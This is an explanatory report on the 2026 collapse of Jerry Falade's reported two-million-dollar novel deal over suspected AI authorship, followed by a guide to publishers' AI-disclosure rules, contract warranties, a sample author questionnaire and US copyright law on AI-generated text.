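# The sale and withdrawal of Jerry Falade's crime novel, and how publishers check a book for AI writing

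## The auction and the withdrawal of the book

*Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* is an unpublished crime novel by Jerry Falade, a Nigerian in his twenties who is studying for a doctorate in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. In the summer of 2026 fourteen American publishers bid for it, and Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, won with an offer of more than two million dollars. On 29 July Falade's literary agents withdrew the book, telling publishers that they could no longer substantiate his assurance that he had written it without artificial intelligence (AI). Falade denies writing the book with AI, and no public evidence settles whether he did.

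The AI at issue is the language model, a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next, and can therefore write prose on request. A novelist can ask one to supply a fact about poisons, suggest plot ideas, tidy a paragraph or write an entire chapter.

People in publishing often don't distinguish between these uses, so this section uses two terms. AI-generated text is wording in the book that a language model produced, even if a person later edited it. AI-assisted writing is a person's own wording, with AI used for research, planning, comment or correction. A novelist who asks a program how police estimate a time of death and writes the scene alone is doing AI-assisted writing. If the novelist instead pastes in the program's description of the corpse and changes a few adjectives, the book contains AI-generated text.

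### How a novel comes to auction

Large publishers buy most of their fiction through literary agents. An agent represents the author, chooses which editors see the manuscript, negotiates the terms and takes a commission from the author's earnings. Agents mostly work on speculation, so one who spends weeks on an unknown writer's manuscript earns nothing for it unless a publisher buys the book. Bransford (2026), a former agent, noted in *$2.5 million book deal canceled over A.I. suspicions (This week in books)* that the American agents' association had that summer allowed its members to sell clients services such as marketing and web design, but still forbade them to charge for editing a book before it goes to publishers.

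During submission, an agent sends a manuscript to editors at publishers and invites offers. Each editor buys books for an imprint, a named publishing line inside a larger company. Minotaur is Macmillan's imprint for crime and mystery. An editor who likes a manuscript usually has to persuade colleagues before making an offer, and has to do so quickly because rivals at other imprints may be reading it too.

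When several publishers want the book, the agent can hold an auction, in which they bid against one another under rules the agent sets. Trade notices give the result in one line. Publishers Weekly (2025), the American trade magazine, reported that Vanessa Aguirre, an editor at Saturday, had "bought, at auction, in a two-book deal, North American rights" to a novel by Meg Smitherman. This means that Aguirre bid against other publishers, committed Saturday to two books, and did not buy the rights outside North America.

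Fourteen bidders is a large number for a book auction. In November 2026, an auction with half as many made a headline in the British trade magazine The Bookseller, *Doubleday wins seven-publisher auction for Nina Potischman's debut novel*.

The winning publisher mainly pays an advance, which the author receives before the book sells, usually in instalments, and which the publisher deducts from later royalties. An author with a $1 million advance receives no further royalties until their share of sales passes $1 million, and ordinarily keeps the advance if sales never get that far, so the publisher carries the risk. In a two-book deal, the publisher also pays for a second novel that may not exist yet, based on its reading of the first, so doubt about who wrote the first book also lowers the value of the second.

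Rights to a novel are divided by territory and medium. If an American publisher buys only the North American rights, the agent offers the foreign rights separately to publishers in Britain, Germany and elsewhere, often through a colleague who specialises in foreign sales. Screen rights, for film or television, go to studios and producers, generally through a talent agency with Hollywood contacts. A big American auction helps the other sales because foreign publishers and producers take it as evidence that the book is worth having. The connections between these sales can also hurt a book's prospects, as they did on 29 July.

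### From the first reading to the winning bid

According to *Jerry Falade Debut Novel Cancelled After $2m Deal Collapses* (Foster, 2026), Marc Gerald, who handled the book's sale at the agency Europa Content, first read Falade's manuscript in June. The novel's hero is a fixer whom people call to clean up crime scenes. Gerald called the manuscript "stunningly good, everyone fell in love with it" and thought it would appeal to everyone. The book was withdrawn less than nine weeks after he first read it.

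About halfway through the submission, an editor told the agents that the novel showed signs of possible AI use. The editor and the editor's employer remain anonymous, and the passages or habits of style that prompted the concern are not public. Gerald told the Bookseller about the editor's concern, and *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million*, a report by the Dallas public radio station KERA, repeated his account.

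When the agents asked Falade about it, he told them he had used no AI in writing or editing the book. Foster quotes Gerald as finding this explanation "clear and credible". Europa ran no detector, which is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), a retrospective on the affair, attributes that choice to Gerald's confidence in Falade's answer at the time. allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026), from the Tunis newspaper La Presse, adds that Gerald considers the technology unreliable. Both reasons may well have influenced the decision.

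Accounts differ on when the agents questioned Falade. The agents wrote in their withdrawal email that they did so during the submission. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* reports that they vetted the book before the bidding started, then went back to Falade after the editor's questions and heard a different story. KERA's account begins with the editor's concerns, followed by the conflicting answers. These accounts are consistent if the agents asked Falade at least twice and his first answer satisfied them but a later one did not.

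It is still unclear whether the editor's warning reached Gerald before the American auction closed. If it did, the agents had already heard a doubt about the book when Minotaur made its offer. But the agents were still offering the novel in other markets after the American sale, and Plagiarism Today reports that they withdrew it while those auctions were under way. The warning may therefore have come in a later round, after Minotaur had won. The coverage doesn't give a date for the American auction or report whether Gerald told any of the bidders what the editor had said.

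The anonymous editor who spoke up may not have been the only one with doubts. The InSneider's *AI Scandal Rocks Publishing World*, the newsletter report that broke the story, cites unnamed insiders who suspected early on that Falade had used AI to some extent. Jeff Sneider, who writes the newsletter and usually covers Hollywood, had heard that Minotaur and other bidders may have put the oddities down to the writer being from overseas. This is hearsay about what unnamed people thought, and Sneider hedged it.

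Despite this, Minotaur outbid thirteen rivals and planned to publish in 2028. Foster reports that Sandy Hodgman of Hodgman Literary, who handled the British rights, had several six-figure bids. According to allAfrica, HarperCollins secured those rights, but Plagiarism Today describes Falade as still fielding offers from abroad when the agents stepped in, which fits Foster's account better. HarperCollins may have made the leading offer, which someone then reported as a purchase.

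Jason Richman of United Talent Agency (UTA), a large Hollywood agency, was also running an auction for the television rights. Producers thought the book could become a series with an international setting and a new crime to clean up each week. The InSneider reports that Falade had met dozens of producers and their executives "over the past few months", though that period was at most two months if Gerald first opened the manuscript in June.

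### The meeting and the email of 29 July

On Wednesday 29 July, Europa decided after a meeting to cut ties with Falade. According to Foster, Gerald said this was because the firm needed to have "total faith" in the work. It is not clear who attended the meeting or whether Falade was there. Film Stories' *The book deal*, drawing on the Guardian, reports that the agency withdrew the novel after conversations with its author, so he had at least some chance to speak before the decision.

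Hodgman sent the email that evening on Gerald's behalf. The agents began by praising "an incredible manuscript that dazzled us" and the leading publishers of the world. They said they were withdrawing the book because they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved" between its origin and its completion. They had vetted the manuscript for AI with Falade during the submission, they said, and "felt trusting in his reassurance" that he had not used AI as a resource in the writing or editing, but they could "no longer substantiate that". They left what the affair might mean for authorship and the industry as "questions for another day", regretted where their enthusiasm had led, and apologised to their publishing partners.

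Two sources reliably establish the text. Sneider printed it the same night with Falade's name removed, and Katsha (2026), in *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations*, quotes the copy that the Guardian saw. The two versions differ by a few words and a British spelling, but not in substance.

The agents said in their statement that they had once felt able to vouch for how the manuscript was created, and no longer did. They did not accuse Falade of having a machine write his book, mention a detector, or describe what he had told them that changed their minds. An agent could make the same statement about an author who had lied or about an honest author who had given a muddled account of his working habits and could not clarify it to the agent's satisfaction. Readers of the news did not always distinguish between these two possibilities.

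According to allAfrica, the email went to international publishers, which would explain why it came from Hodgman, the agent for the British sale, and not from Gerald. There is no public account of how Europa told the news to Minotaur, the only firm that had won an auction.

Sneider telephoned Falade that night. Falade asked not to be named because he was a scholarship student in the United States, so Sneider called him "Michael" and the novel "Crime Novel". Within days, the Guardian, the New York Post and the Wall Street Journal had named Falade. Film Stories reported that the screen rights came off the market along with the book. SmarterArticles quotes Gerald as saying of the agency's role, "We feel terrible for putting this into the universe".

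### Falade's replies

"The accusations are wrong, and I am completely innocent," Falade told Sneider on the phone. He said that he had been on the verge of success when rumours started, that nobody asked him anything, and that his agency failed to stand by him. He said it all happened within about six hours. He suspected a disgruntled agent of starting the rumour, but would not name the person or give any evidence that Sneider could print. He offered the manuscript's file data as proof that he wrote it himself.

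He also argued to Sneider that the world's top publishers would not have taken part in the auction if the book were really AI. Fourteen publishers wanting the novel shows that they liked it, but it doesn't show how well editors can tell a machine's prose from a person's. At least one editor who read the book did raise a concern.

On social media he wrote, "I'll talk when the time is right," and "Definitely innocent!!!" In another post he called himself "just a boy in my 20's" and said he could not understand why anyone was witch-hunting him. KERA, which quoted these posts in August, tried to reach Falade, Gerald and Minotaur, but none of them responded. The university told the station that the book had nothing to do with his work there and declined to say more.

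Falade also told the Bookseller that he feared someone had run his book through faulty detection software, which Gerald denied doing. He told the Guardian that racial bias lay behind the suspicion.

Falade gave his fullest account of how he used AI in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. He said he had used it only for research, running an open-source language model on his own computer. Anyone can download such a model and use it without going through the company that made it. He said his research included chemicals that can dissolve a human body, which allAfrica describes as central to the plot, and that he wanted to look into such things discreetly.

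The explanation seems plausible, since a chemist writing about the disposal of corpses has good reason to keep his questions out of a search engine's records. But running the model on a private machine now puts him at a disadvantage, because no outside company has a log that might have shown what he did and did not ask for. He describes AI-assisted writing and denies that the book contains any AI-generated text.

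### The price and the state of the contract

No public announcement gave the terms of the sale. When Sneider published, Publishers Weekly had not yet written about the deal, and Falade declined to discuss figures with him. Reports of the price became public only after the sale collapsed. They came mostly from unnamed sources, and the figures vary.

| Account | Price | State of the deal |
|---|---|---|
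| The InSneider, 29 July | At least $2.5m and possibly $4m, for two books | Signed; Falade would have to return money |
| Bransford, from Publishers Lunch, 31 July | $2.5m for two books | Minotaur won it at auction; the agents ended it |
| Foster, 1 August | More than $2m | An offer |
| Katsha, from the Guardian, 7 August | More than $2m | An offer |
| KERA, August | More than $2m | Minotaur had purchased the rights |
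| Plagiarism Today, undated | More than $2m for two books | Signed, then terminated |
| allAfrica, 17 August | $2.4m for two books | Minotaur had won the auction |
| SmarterArticles, 16 November | $2.4m for two books | A deal until 29 July |

The deal was most likely worth about $2.5 million for two novels. Reports of "more than $2m", $2.4 million and $2.5 million are compatible, since the last two could differ only by rounding. Sneider gave $4 million as a possible figure without explaining where it came from. Later accounts of the sale did not adopt it, though Plagiarism Today cites it as the top of the range.

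The state of the contract is harder to determine. People in the book trade speak of a "deal" as soon as an author accepts an offer, but the contract can take weeks to draw up and sign, and the first instalment of the advance is commonly due on signature. Knowing that Falade had a deal with Minotaur therefore doesn't establish whether he had a contract or had received any money.

Sneider is the main source for the view that Falade had both signed a contract and been paid. He wrote that Falade had signed and would now have to return the money because Minotaur was likely to cancel. Falade gave this some support in the same conversation when he described himself as a Black man who "signed a life-changing contract". But he was upset and speaking loosely, and he also mentioned his "book deals" when the foreign sales were probably still open. Plagiarism Today repeats the claim about the money, but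 its only source is Sneider. The evidence against the claim is that other accounts mention only an offer, and that the timing was tight. Gerald read the book in June at the earliest, and the submission and auction had to take place before anyone could draft a contract. That leaves July for the drafting, signing and payment, which would be fast but possible for a determined publisher.

Whether Falade had signed a contract affects what the agents could do on 29 July. An agent can withdraw a book while it is still for sale. Once the author and publisher have signed, the contract is between the two of them, and an agent's email does not ordinarily end it. A signed contract would normally also contain a warranty, a promise of fact such as that the author wrote the book, with consequences if the promise is false. If Falade had signed, the deal was not over that night unless he or Minotaur had taken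 some further step to end it. He told Sneider that the publisher was still willing to hear his side.

### Whether anyone asked him, and what he answered

Falade complained that "no one asked me anything," which seems to directly contradict the agents, who wrote that they had vetted the manuscript with him and relied on his reassurance. Plagiarism Today presents the two accounts as conflicting and takes Falade to mean that nobody ever asked him about AI.

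His complaint to Sneider was narrower than that. He was describing the hours in which the rumours spread, and he may have meant only that people talked and his agency dropped him without anyone first asking him for an explanation. If so, he was not necessarily denying the earlier conversation. Foster also reports him as saying that he used no AI in writing or editing the book, which is the statement Gerald said he had found credible.

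The two accounts still disagree. Gerald told the Bookseller that Falade gave conflicting answers after the editor raised concerns, which would require Falade to have been asked more than once. If Gerald is right, at least one more conversation took place before the withdrawal, and Falade's description of the last day omits it. The two men may differ over what counts as asking. If a worried agent phoned with news of the latest bids and mixed in a few questions, a first-time author might take the call for a chat even though the agent considered it an inquiry.

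The most important detail of the affair, what changed in Falade's story, is missing. KERA relays that he gave "conflicting answers", Plagiarism Today says that aspects of his story changed, and SmarterArticles says much the same, but none of them gives an example. The obvious candidate is his use of AI for research. Falade first assured the agents that he had not used AI as a resource in the writing or editorial process, and he later told the Wall Street Journal that he had used it to look things up. Whether those statements conflict depends on whether writing a novel includes the research or only the making of sentences.

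That guess is uncertain because the interview came after the withdrawal. It shows what Falade told a newspaper, which may not be what he told Gerald. He may have told his agents about the research from the beginning, and they may have come across something else, such as an inconsistency about dates or an admission that he had asked a program for comments on a chapter. Gerald could clear this up by publishing the questions and answers, but he has not done so, perhaps partly because an agent owes a duty of confidence even to a former client.

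### Who ended the deal

According to several summaries, the publisher cancelled the book. The clearest example comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose online monitor collects reports of harm involving AI. The OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that Minotaur cancelled the contract after detection tools raised suspicions. A second entry three days later, *Author Loses $2M Book Deal After AI Use Allegations Spark Controversy* (2026), reports that the agent and the publishers withdrew their support together.

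Both entries are labelled as AI-generated, and the monitor carries a warning not to take them as the organisation's official view. The earlier entry misspells the author's name as "Valade". The entries also classify the event differently. The earlier one lists it as a hazard, meaning that it could have led to harm, and the later one as an incident, meaning that it did.

The agents' email contradicts the first entry on the main point. They wrote that they were withdrawing the book because they had lost confidence. Gerald has said that the decision was not based on a detector. According to Bransford, Publishers Lunch also reported that the agents ended the deal. Outsiders did run detectors on the manuscript, which may be why the software came to be reported as a cause. Minotaur could have cancelled separately, before or after the email, but the coverage contains no statement from the imprint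 or Macmillan saying so.

Plagiarism Today concludes that Europa's agents must have had serious reservations, because an agent is supposed to protect the author's interests, much as a lawyer does, and the agency gave up a large commission by withdrawing the book. The site puts that commission at 15 per cent or more, which is at least $300,000 on a $2 million sale. At $2.4 million, the same rate comes to $360,000, before any foreign or screen sales. The site adds that the agents' reservations do not make the allegations true.

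The lost commission is persuasive evidence of what the agents believed, but much weaker evidence about the book itself. Agents depend on their reputation with a small number of editors, to whom they will soon want to sell other clients' novels. If an agency pressed on with a doubtful book that was then exposed, its reputation would suffer for years. Falade made the same point with some bitterness when he told Sneider that in such a case "everyone tries to protect themselves and their own reputations". An agency protecting its reputation would drop a book it believed to be fraudulent, but it might also drop one it believed was probably genuine if it could not prove this to a nervous buyer.

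### What is established and what is missing

The main events of the sale are well established. Gerald took the book on in June. An editor voiced a suspicion during the submission, and the agents accepted Falade's first assurance. Minotaur won a fourteen-way auction, and on 29 July the agents withdrew the novel in an email whose text is public. Falade has denied writing the book with AI every time he has spoken about it, and he acknowledges using a language model for research.

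A contract or a short statement from Macmillan would settle the disputes over the exact price and over who pulled out. The disagreement between Falade and Gerald about what was asked, when, and what the answer was is harder to settle, because the public has only each man's brief description of the conversations, as relayed by reporters.

There is no finding on how the novel was written. The manuscript is not public, and neither are the reasons for the editor's concern or the answers that made Falade's agents lose trust in him. Falade told the Wall Street Journal that he had hired a lawyer and would keep trying to get the book published. A mid-November SmarterArticles retrospective named no new publisher and quoted no statement from Macmillan.

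## Asking the author how AI was used

A novelist who asked a chatbot about poisons but wrote every sentence alone can truthfully answer "did you use AI?" with yes, if the question covers research, or no, if it covers only the wording. This distinction may explain the difference between what Falade told his agents and what he told a newspaper.

In a similar case in Britain in November 2026, Sara O'Keefe of the agency Andrew Nurnberg Associates stopped representing a first-time novelist, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. In a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack, O'Keefe wrote that she had asked Mertens about AI use on their first call, and that Mertens "said categorically that she had not" used it. After a publisher's detector flagged the novel, Mertens acknowledged using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but denied using a language model to write her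 prose. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that she has also denied it publicly. Grammarly offers to rewrite whole paragraphs, though many writers think of it as a spelling checker, so an agent can't tell from the program's name alone how a writer used it.

An agent will learn more by asking what the author did, with which program, and whether any of its wording stayed in the book.

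### A scale of uses

Suppose a novelist is writing a scene in which a detective finds a body in a bath. The lightest use of AI is looking up facts, such as what lye does to skin. The novelist might also plan the plot with a model by asking who else could have had a key to the house. After writing the scene, the novelist can use a program to correct the spelling and grammar, or get feedback from a model, such as that the detective takes too long to reach the bathroom. All of this is AI-assisted writing, because the novelist still chooses the words.

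A novelist can ask a model to rewrite a paragraph to make it tenser, then keep the new version. A model can also draft a scene from notes or a whole novel from an outline. Rewriting and drafting both put AI-generated text in the book.

### What current rules require

Amazon has the clearest public definitions. They apply to Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its self-publishing service, and date from September 2023 (Cader, *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*, 2023). KDP's *Content Guidelines* require authors to declare text that an AI tool created, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", but not AI-assisted work, which covers brainstorming and using AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" their own text. Authors make the declaration to Amazon, and the rule does not require them to tell readers.

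The *Author AI FAQ* (2025) from Hachette Book Group, one of the Big Five American publishers, requires authors to give their editor "a summary of the nature of any use" of AI in creating the text, no later than submission. Hachette said it would add this requirement to its contracts. An annex exempts brainstorming, research, and corrections made with Microsoft Word or similar tools. The work must be the author's own and "not generated by AI technology".

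Whitney Foster wrote in *Publishing's Thoughts on AI* that none of the Big Five had issued a public, house-wide rule forbidding authors to use AI tools. Hachette's instructions are consistent with this, since they allow many tools and the company marks the instructions as not meant for distribution. If Foster is right, Minotaur's parent, Macmillan, had no public ban that Falade could have looked up before answering his agents.

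Authors have asked for firmer rules. Michigan Public (2025) reported that more than 70 of them, including Dennis Lehane and Lauren Groff, had signed an open letter asking publishers to promise never to release books "created by machines". Penguin Random House told Publishers Weekly that its contracts require "original" work and that it trains editors to agree on AI limits with each author. An author there may therefore find those limits in an editor's email, and should keep that email.

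The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, offers a model clause that authors and agents can propose to publishers. It requires an author to disclose any AI-generated text in the manuscript and to include no more than "[a de minimis/5%]". The brackets leave the parties to choose between 5 per cent and "de minimis", a legal term for an amount too small to matter. In a 90,000-word novel, 5 per cent is 4,500 words, enough for a chapter. The clause has no method for counting sentences that a person and a model both worked on.

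Literary agencies can be stricter. Dystel, Goderich & Bourret's *Statement on AI Policy* requires that "no generative AI is used to compose or create any part" of a client's work. O'Keefe said her agency's client agreement prohibits AI in the creation of a work "beyond background research".

The table applies four of these rules to the scale. Where a rule does not mention a use, the entry is based on the most natural reading of the rule's wording.

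| Use | Amazon KDP | Hachette Book Group | Authors Guild clause | Nurnberg agreement, as O'Keefe described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | No declaration | Exempt | Outside the clause | Allowed |
| Planning the plot | No declaration | Exempt as brainstorming | Outside the clause | Barred |
| Spelling and grammar | No declaration | Exempt with Word or similar tools | Outside the clause | Barred on a literal reading |
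| Comments on a draft | No declaration | Not on the exempt list, so ask the editor | Outside the clause | Barred on a literal reading |
| Rewriting sentences | No declaration if the author wrote the original | Declare anything beyond Word-style corrections | Probably disclose and count towards the limit | Barred |
| Drafting scenes | Declare | Breaks the rule on original work | Disclose, within the limit | Barred |
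| Drafting the whole | Declare | Breaks the rule on original work | Over the limit | Barred |

The rules differ most over rewriting. Amazon's depend on who wrote the first version. If a novelist writes a paragraph and a model rewrites it, Amazon calls the result AI-assisted, although most of the wording is now the model's. If a model writes the paragraph and the novelist rewrites it, Amazon calls the result AI-generated, even though it could contain the same share of machine wording. An author who has learned Amazon's terms may therefore tell an agent in good faith that a book is only "AI-assisted" when a model wrote many of its sentences.

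The Nurnberg wording, by contrast, is too broad. Read literally, it forbids the grammar checker in Word, which Hachette says uses AI. Few agents can intend that. Authors who know they have already broken a rule trivially also have less reason to report a serious breach.

### How a warranty works

When an author signs a publishing contract, some of these answers become warranties. Hachette's authors, for example, promise that the work is original to them and that they can grant the exclusive rights they are selling. Before the contract is signed, bidders in an auction can rely only on the agent's word and what the author told the agent.

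If an author warrants without qualification that a book contains no AI-generated text, the author is ordinarily in breach if any turns up, even if they didn't know about it. A careful agent may ask to add "to the best of the author's knowledge". Publishers have reason to resist, because they would then have to prove what the author knew as well as what the book contains.

If a contract requires only that the book be "original," an author who spent months directing a model could claim to have met that requirement. When the Authors Guild announced its clause, it said the disclosure duty and the limit make clear that "original to the author" means the author, and not AI, wrote the text.

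Remedies for a false warranty vary by contract, but the usual ones are termination, repayment and indemnity. Termination normally returns the rights to the author. Some contracts first give the author time to fix the problem, perhaps by rewriting the affected pages. A court may decide that a few stray AI-written sentences are too minor a breach to justify termination, unless the contract provides otherwise.

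Authors may have to repay more than they received. Suppose a publisher agrees to an advance of $2.5 million in four equal instalments and pays the first, $625,000, on signature. An agent on 15 per cent keeps $93,750, and the author receives $531,250 before tax. If the contract requires the author to return everything the publisher has paid, the author owes $625,000. Whether the agent gives back the commission depends on the separate agreement between agent and author.

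An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If a model had reproduced another novelist's sentences and that novelist sued, the author might have to pay the publisher's legal costs and any settlement. A broadly worded indemnity could also cover claims from foreign publishers that had bought the book, so the author could owe more than the advance.

To claim a breach of warranty, the publisher would normally have to show that the author's promise about AI use was false. In an American civil case, the evidence must make this more likely than not, so doubt about the book is not enough. Publishers can make this easier by requiring authors to keep drafts and produce them on request, since it is much easier to prove that a draft is missing than to prove where a sentence came from. Even then, an author who has spent the advance may be unable to repay it, so a publisher is better off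 getting an accurate answer before signing.

### Four hard cases

Using AI for chemical research of the kind Falade describes is among the lightest uses, and none of the four rules in the table requires an author to declare it. But if a novelist copies two sentences from a model's answer into a chapter, those sentences are AI-generated text, even if the novelist remembers the whole exchange as research. An agent should therefore ask whether any wording from the answers went into the book.

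An author who used no AI may also have worked with someone who did. Before Hachette cancelled the American edition of her horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026, Mia Ballard said that she had not used AI but a person who edited the book had. An author can then truthfully say "I did not use AI" and still have given a false warranty about the text. Authors can protect themselves by getting the same warranty in writing from any freelance editor, along with a copy of the edits. Ghostwriters raise the same problem. A working group convened by the firm Gotham Ghostwriters released guidelines in April 2026 that, according to Mediabistro (2026), address disclosure and what "no AI" means in a writing contract.

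A contract that bans AI may not keep it out of a book. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026), from a company that sells AI writing software, reports that Tor withdrew a fantasy novel's cover although its contracts with both the author and the artist banned AI. Ilona Andrews now plans to ask for the project files of all commissioned art. Publishers can also introduce AI wording themselves. The A.V. Club's *How AI tools are souring relationships between publishers and authors* summarises a Wired feature in which bestselling authors complained anonymously that Big Five publishers were forcing AI tools into the workflow, with results that included invented quotations. The Authors Guild also has a clause in which the publisher promises not to use AI for substantial editing. An author's answer about AI use should therefore cover a specific dated file,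 so that the author isn't blamed for changes made after delivery.

Luke Stoffel's case is harder to classify, although he has been open about his methods. His comic memoir *How to Win One Million Dollars and $#!T Glitter* won a 2026 Benjamin Franklin Award from the Independent Book Publishers Association. In *Confessions of an award-winning AI memoirist*, Stoffel (2026) wrote that three judges read the book with its disclosure and gave it a medal. He is dyslexic and could not afford an editor, and he describes AI as his copy editor, brainstorming partner and test reader. Those roles are mostly AI-assisted writing. But he also says that he "wrote it with a machine", and that when the machine generated junk, he made it change the words back. This suggests the model was changing his sentences, and he does not say how many of its changes he kept.

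Stoffel's book could therefore fall on either side of Amazon's line and the Guild's 5 per cent threshold, and Dystel, Goderich & Bourret would probably refuse it if the model wrote any of its passages. An agent could settle much of this by asking which passages contain wording he did not write. He may be able to answer, because he keeps plain-text files on his computer that track all seven of his manuscripts.

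Coral Hart, a South African who writes under pseudonyms, is an extreme case of AI use. In the Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), she described her method to the news agency AFP. She sets the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and her system then drafts the whole book in one sequence. AI runs a structural edit and a second pass for continuity errors, such as eyes that change colour. Finally, a human proofreader does some rewriting and removes any remaining "AI tells", which are habits of style that readers associate with machines. Under Amazon's rule, these books are AI-generated, however good the outline or the proofreading.

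Hart told AFP that she mentions AI only when a sales platform requires it. According to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), she told the Guardian that she advises other authors not to disclose it. She can follow Amazon's rule without telling her readers, because the declaration goes to the company. Under a Hachette contract she would have to explain her method to her editor, and her books would fail the requirement of original work anyway. She also said that in 16 years "nobody's asked me what my creative process was". Publishers have good reason to ask, because an author who is never asked can keep quiet about AI without lying.

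### Why authors disclose or stay silent

Authors have practical reasons not to disclose that they used AI. Stoffel writes that agents and publishers vanish once he explains how he made the book. Elizabeth Ann West's company publishes only AI-generated novels and labels them on Amazon. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*, citing the New York Times, quotes her as saying of hidden AI that "it sells just fine". Hart, who has gone public about using AI, told AFP that she had received tens of thousands of hate messages and several death threats.

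Even discussing the subject can cause trouble. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* reports that the Society, a British writers' union, withdrew from its own charter in October 2026, about a week after launching it. Authors who have only used AI to test a plot may reasonably fear that an agent will put them in the same category as Hart. About a third of the more than 1,200 authors in a BookBub survey, also reported by The Decoder, were using generative AI for plotting, outlining and similar work.

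Hidden AI use can surface at any time after publication. 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels* reported that readers of the romance novel *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2* found a chatbot's note in the third chapter about rewriting the passage in another novelist's style. According to Harvard Gazette's *Do you have a guilty AI secret?* (2026), a writer whose book was about truth in the age of AI acknowledged using AI after the New York Times found fabricated or misattributed quotations. The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien and, according to Entangled Text, gave undisclosed AI use as the reason.

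An author who tells an editor about three machine-written pages before signing can offer to replace them. After publication, the same pages may breach a warranty and weaken the publisher's copyright. Disclosure is therefore safer for authors who made light or moderate use of AI, provided that the agent treats it as ordinary. Someone like Hart has less reason to disclose, because a truthful answer would immediately end most sales to a large publisher, while the AI use might never be discovered. A questionnaire will not persuade such an author to confess, but it replaces a vague denial with specific statements that someone can test.

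### A questionnaire

It is best to ask the author on a written form, before submission and apart from any discussion of offers. Authors should be able to add dated corrections, so that a detail remembered late does not look like a changed story. The agent can then send the same form to every bidder, and the winning publisher can attach it to the contract. At the end of 2026, Kelly Farber's *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection* called for collective action by agents, and a shared form would suit that aim.

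University presses already ask for some of this detail. University of London Press' *Artificial Intelligence policy* requires authors to declare how they used AI and "whereabouts" in the manuscript. The location helps editors weigh a detector's results alongside the author's disclosure, which University of Chicago Press' *AI Guidelines* (2026) allow. If an author has declared using AI to rewrite two paragraphs in chapter 12, a detector may flag that chapter, but the editor should talk to the author again if it flags chapter 3.

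Here is such a form, with answers from an imaginary crime novelist.

| Question | Sample answer | What could confirm or contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Which file do these answers cover, and who has worked on its wording? | The draft of 3 May, 91,200 words. I wrote it, and a freelance editor marked it up in March. | The dated file, the editor's invoice and the marked-up copy |
| Which AI tools did any of you use, and when? Include features inside Word or Grammarly. | ChatGPT from January to April, and Grammarly in April. The editor used none. | Account histories and a signed note from the editor |
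| What did you look up, and did you copy any wording from the answers? | The effects of lye and the rules for inquests. I copied nothing. | Saved conversations, set beside the relevant chapters |
| Did you keep any plot turn, character or title that AI suggested? | The brother's alibi in chapter 9. | Outlines from before and after that conversation |
| Did AI comment on a draft? What did you change? | It called chapter 2 slow, and I cut a page. | The comments and both versions of the chapter |
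| Did AI rewrite anything that you kept? Where? | Two paragraphs in chapter 12, about 140 words. | The earlier version of chapter 12 |
| Did AI draft any passage, even one you later changed? Where? | No. | Successive drafts of the scenes |
| Which records do you have, and may a publisher see them in confidence? | Weekly drafts since 2024 and two notebooks. Yes. | The records themselves |

Given these answers, the novelist could publish through Amazon without declaring the use of AI, but would have to give Hachette a short summary covering the comments and the rewritten paragraphs. Under the Guild's clause, the novelist would disclose about 0.15 per cent of the text, far below the 5 per cent limit. Dystel, Goderich & Bourret's rule has no minimum, so that agency would probably ask the novelist to write the two paragraphs again before taking the book on.

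## What a publisher could lose in copyright

Minotaur offered more than two million dollars to be the only publisher that could sell Falade's novel in its territory. American copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, sell and translate a book and to adapt it for the screen, generally until 70 years after the author's death. The author passes some of these rights to a publisher in return for the advance and royalties. A new bestseller therefore normally has one American publisher, while many editions of *Pride and Prejudice*, which is out of copyright, compete on price.

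Copyright begins when the author writes the words down, but an American owner normally has to register the work with the U.S. Copyright Office before suing someone for copying it.

American law recognises only human authors, so a publisher can't get an exclusive right to wording that a language model produced by itself. Plagiarism Today wrote that Falade's publisher could in theory have paid millions for a book that anyone was free to copy, though it called this an extreme example. Film Stories went further and questioned the copyright in any book or script written "with the assistance of AI".

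The first claim is true only if a model wrote nearly the whole book, and the second is wrong as a general rule. A novel with some AI-generated text still has a copyright, which covers what people contributed to it, and writing that is only AI-assisted keeps its full protection.

### The Copyright Office's rules

The rule about human authors is much older than language models. In 1884 the Supreme Court considered whether a photograph could have an author, since a camera makes the picture. It ruled that the photographer was the author because he had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and draperies.

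In 1997, a federal appeals court ruled on a book whose text supposedly came from "non-human spiritual beings". It held that copyright covered the human selection and arrangement of the messages, but not the messages themselves. A novel that mixes human and AI-generated chapters is in a similar position.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) applied this history to AI. A month earlier, the Office had reviewed its registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. It replaced the registration with one that covered Kashtanova's text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

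The guidance gives the example of someone who asks a program for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style. That person isn't the poem's author, because the program determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. If a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, applicants must tell the Office and exclude that material from their claim. Those who have already registered a work without disclosing it can file a correction. If they don't, the Office may cancel the registration, or a court may disregard it.

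The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) says that a writer can brainstorm with a model, or consult an outline it produced, without affecting the copyright in the book they then write. If Falade used a model only for research, as he says, his copyright covers the whole novel.

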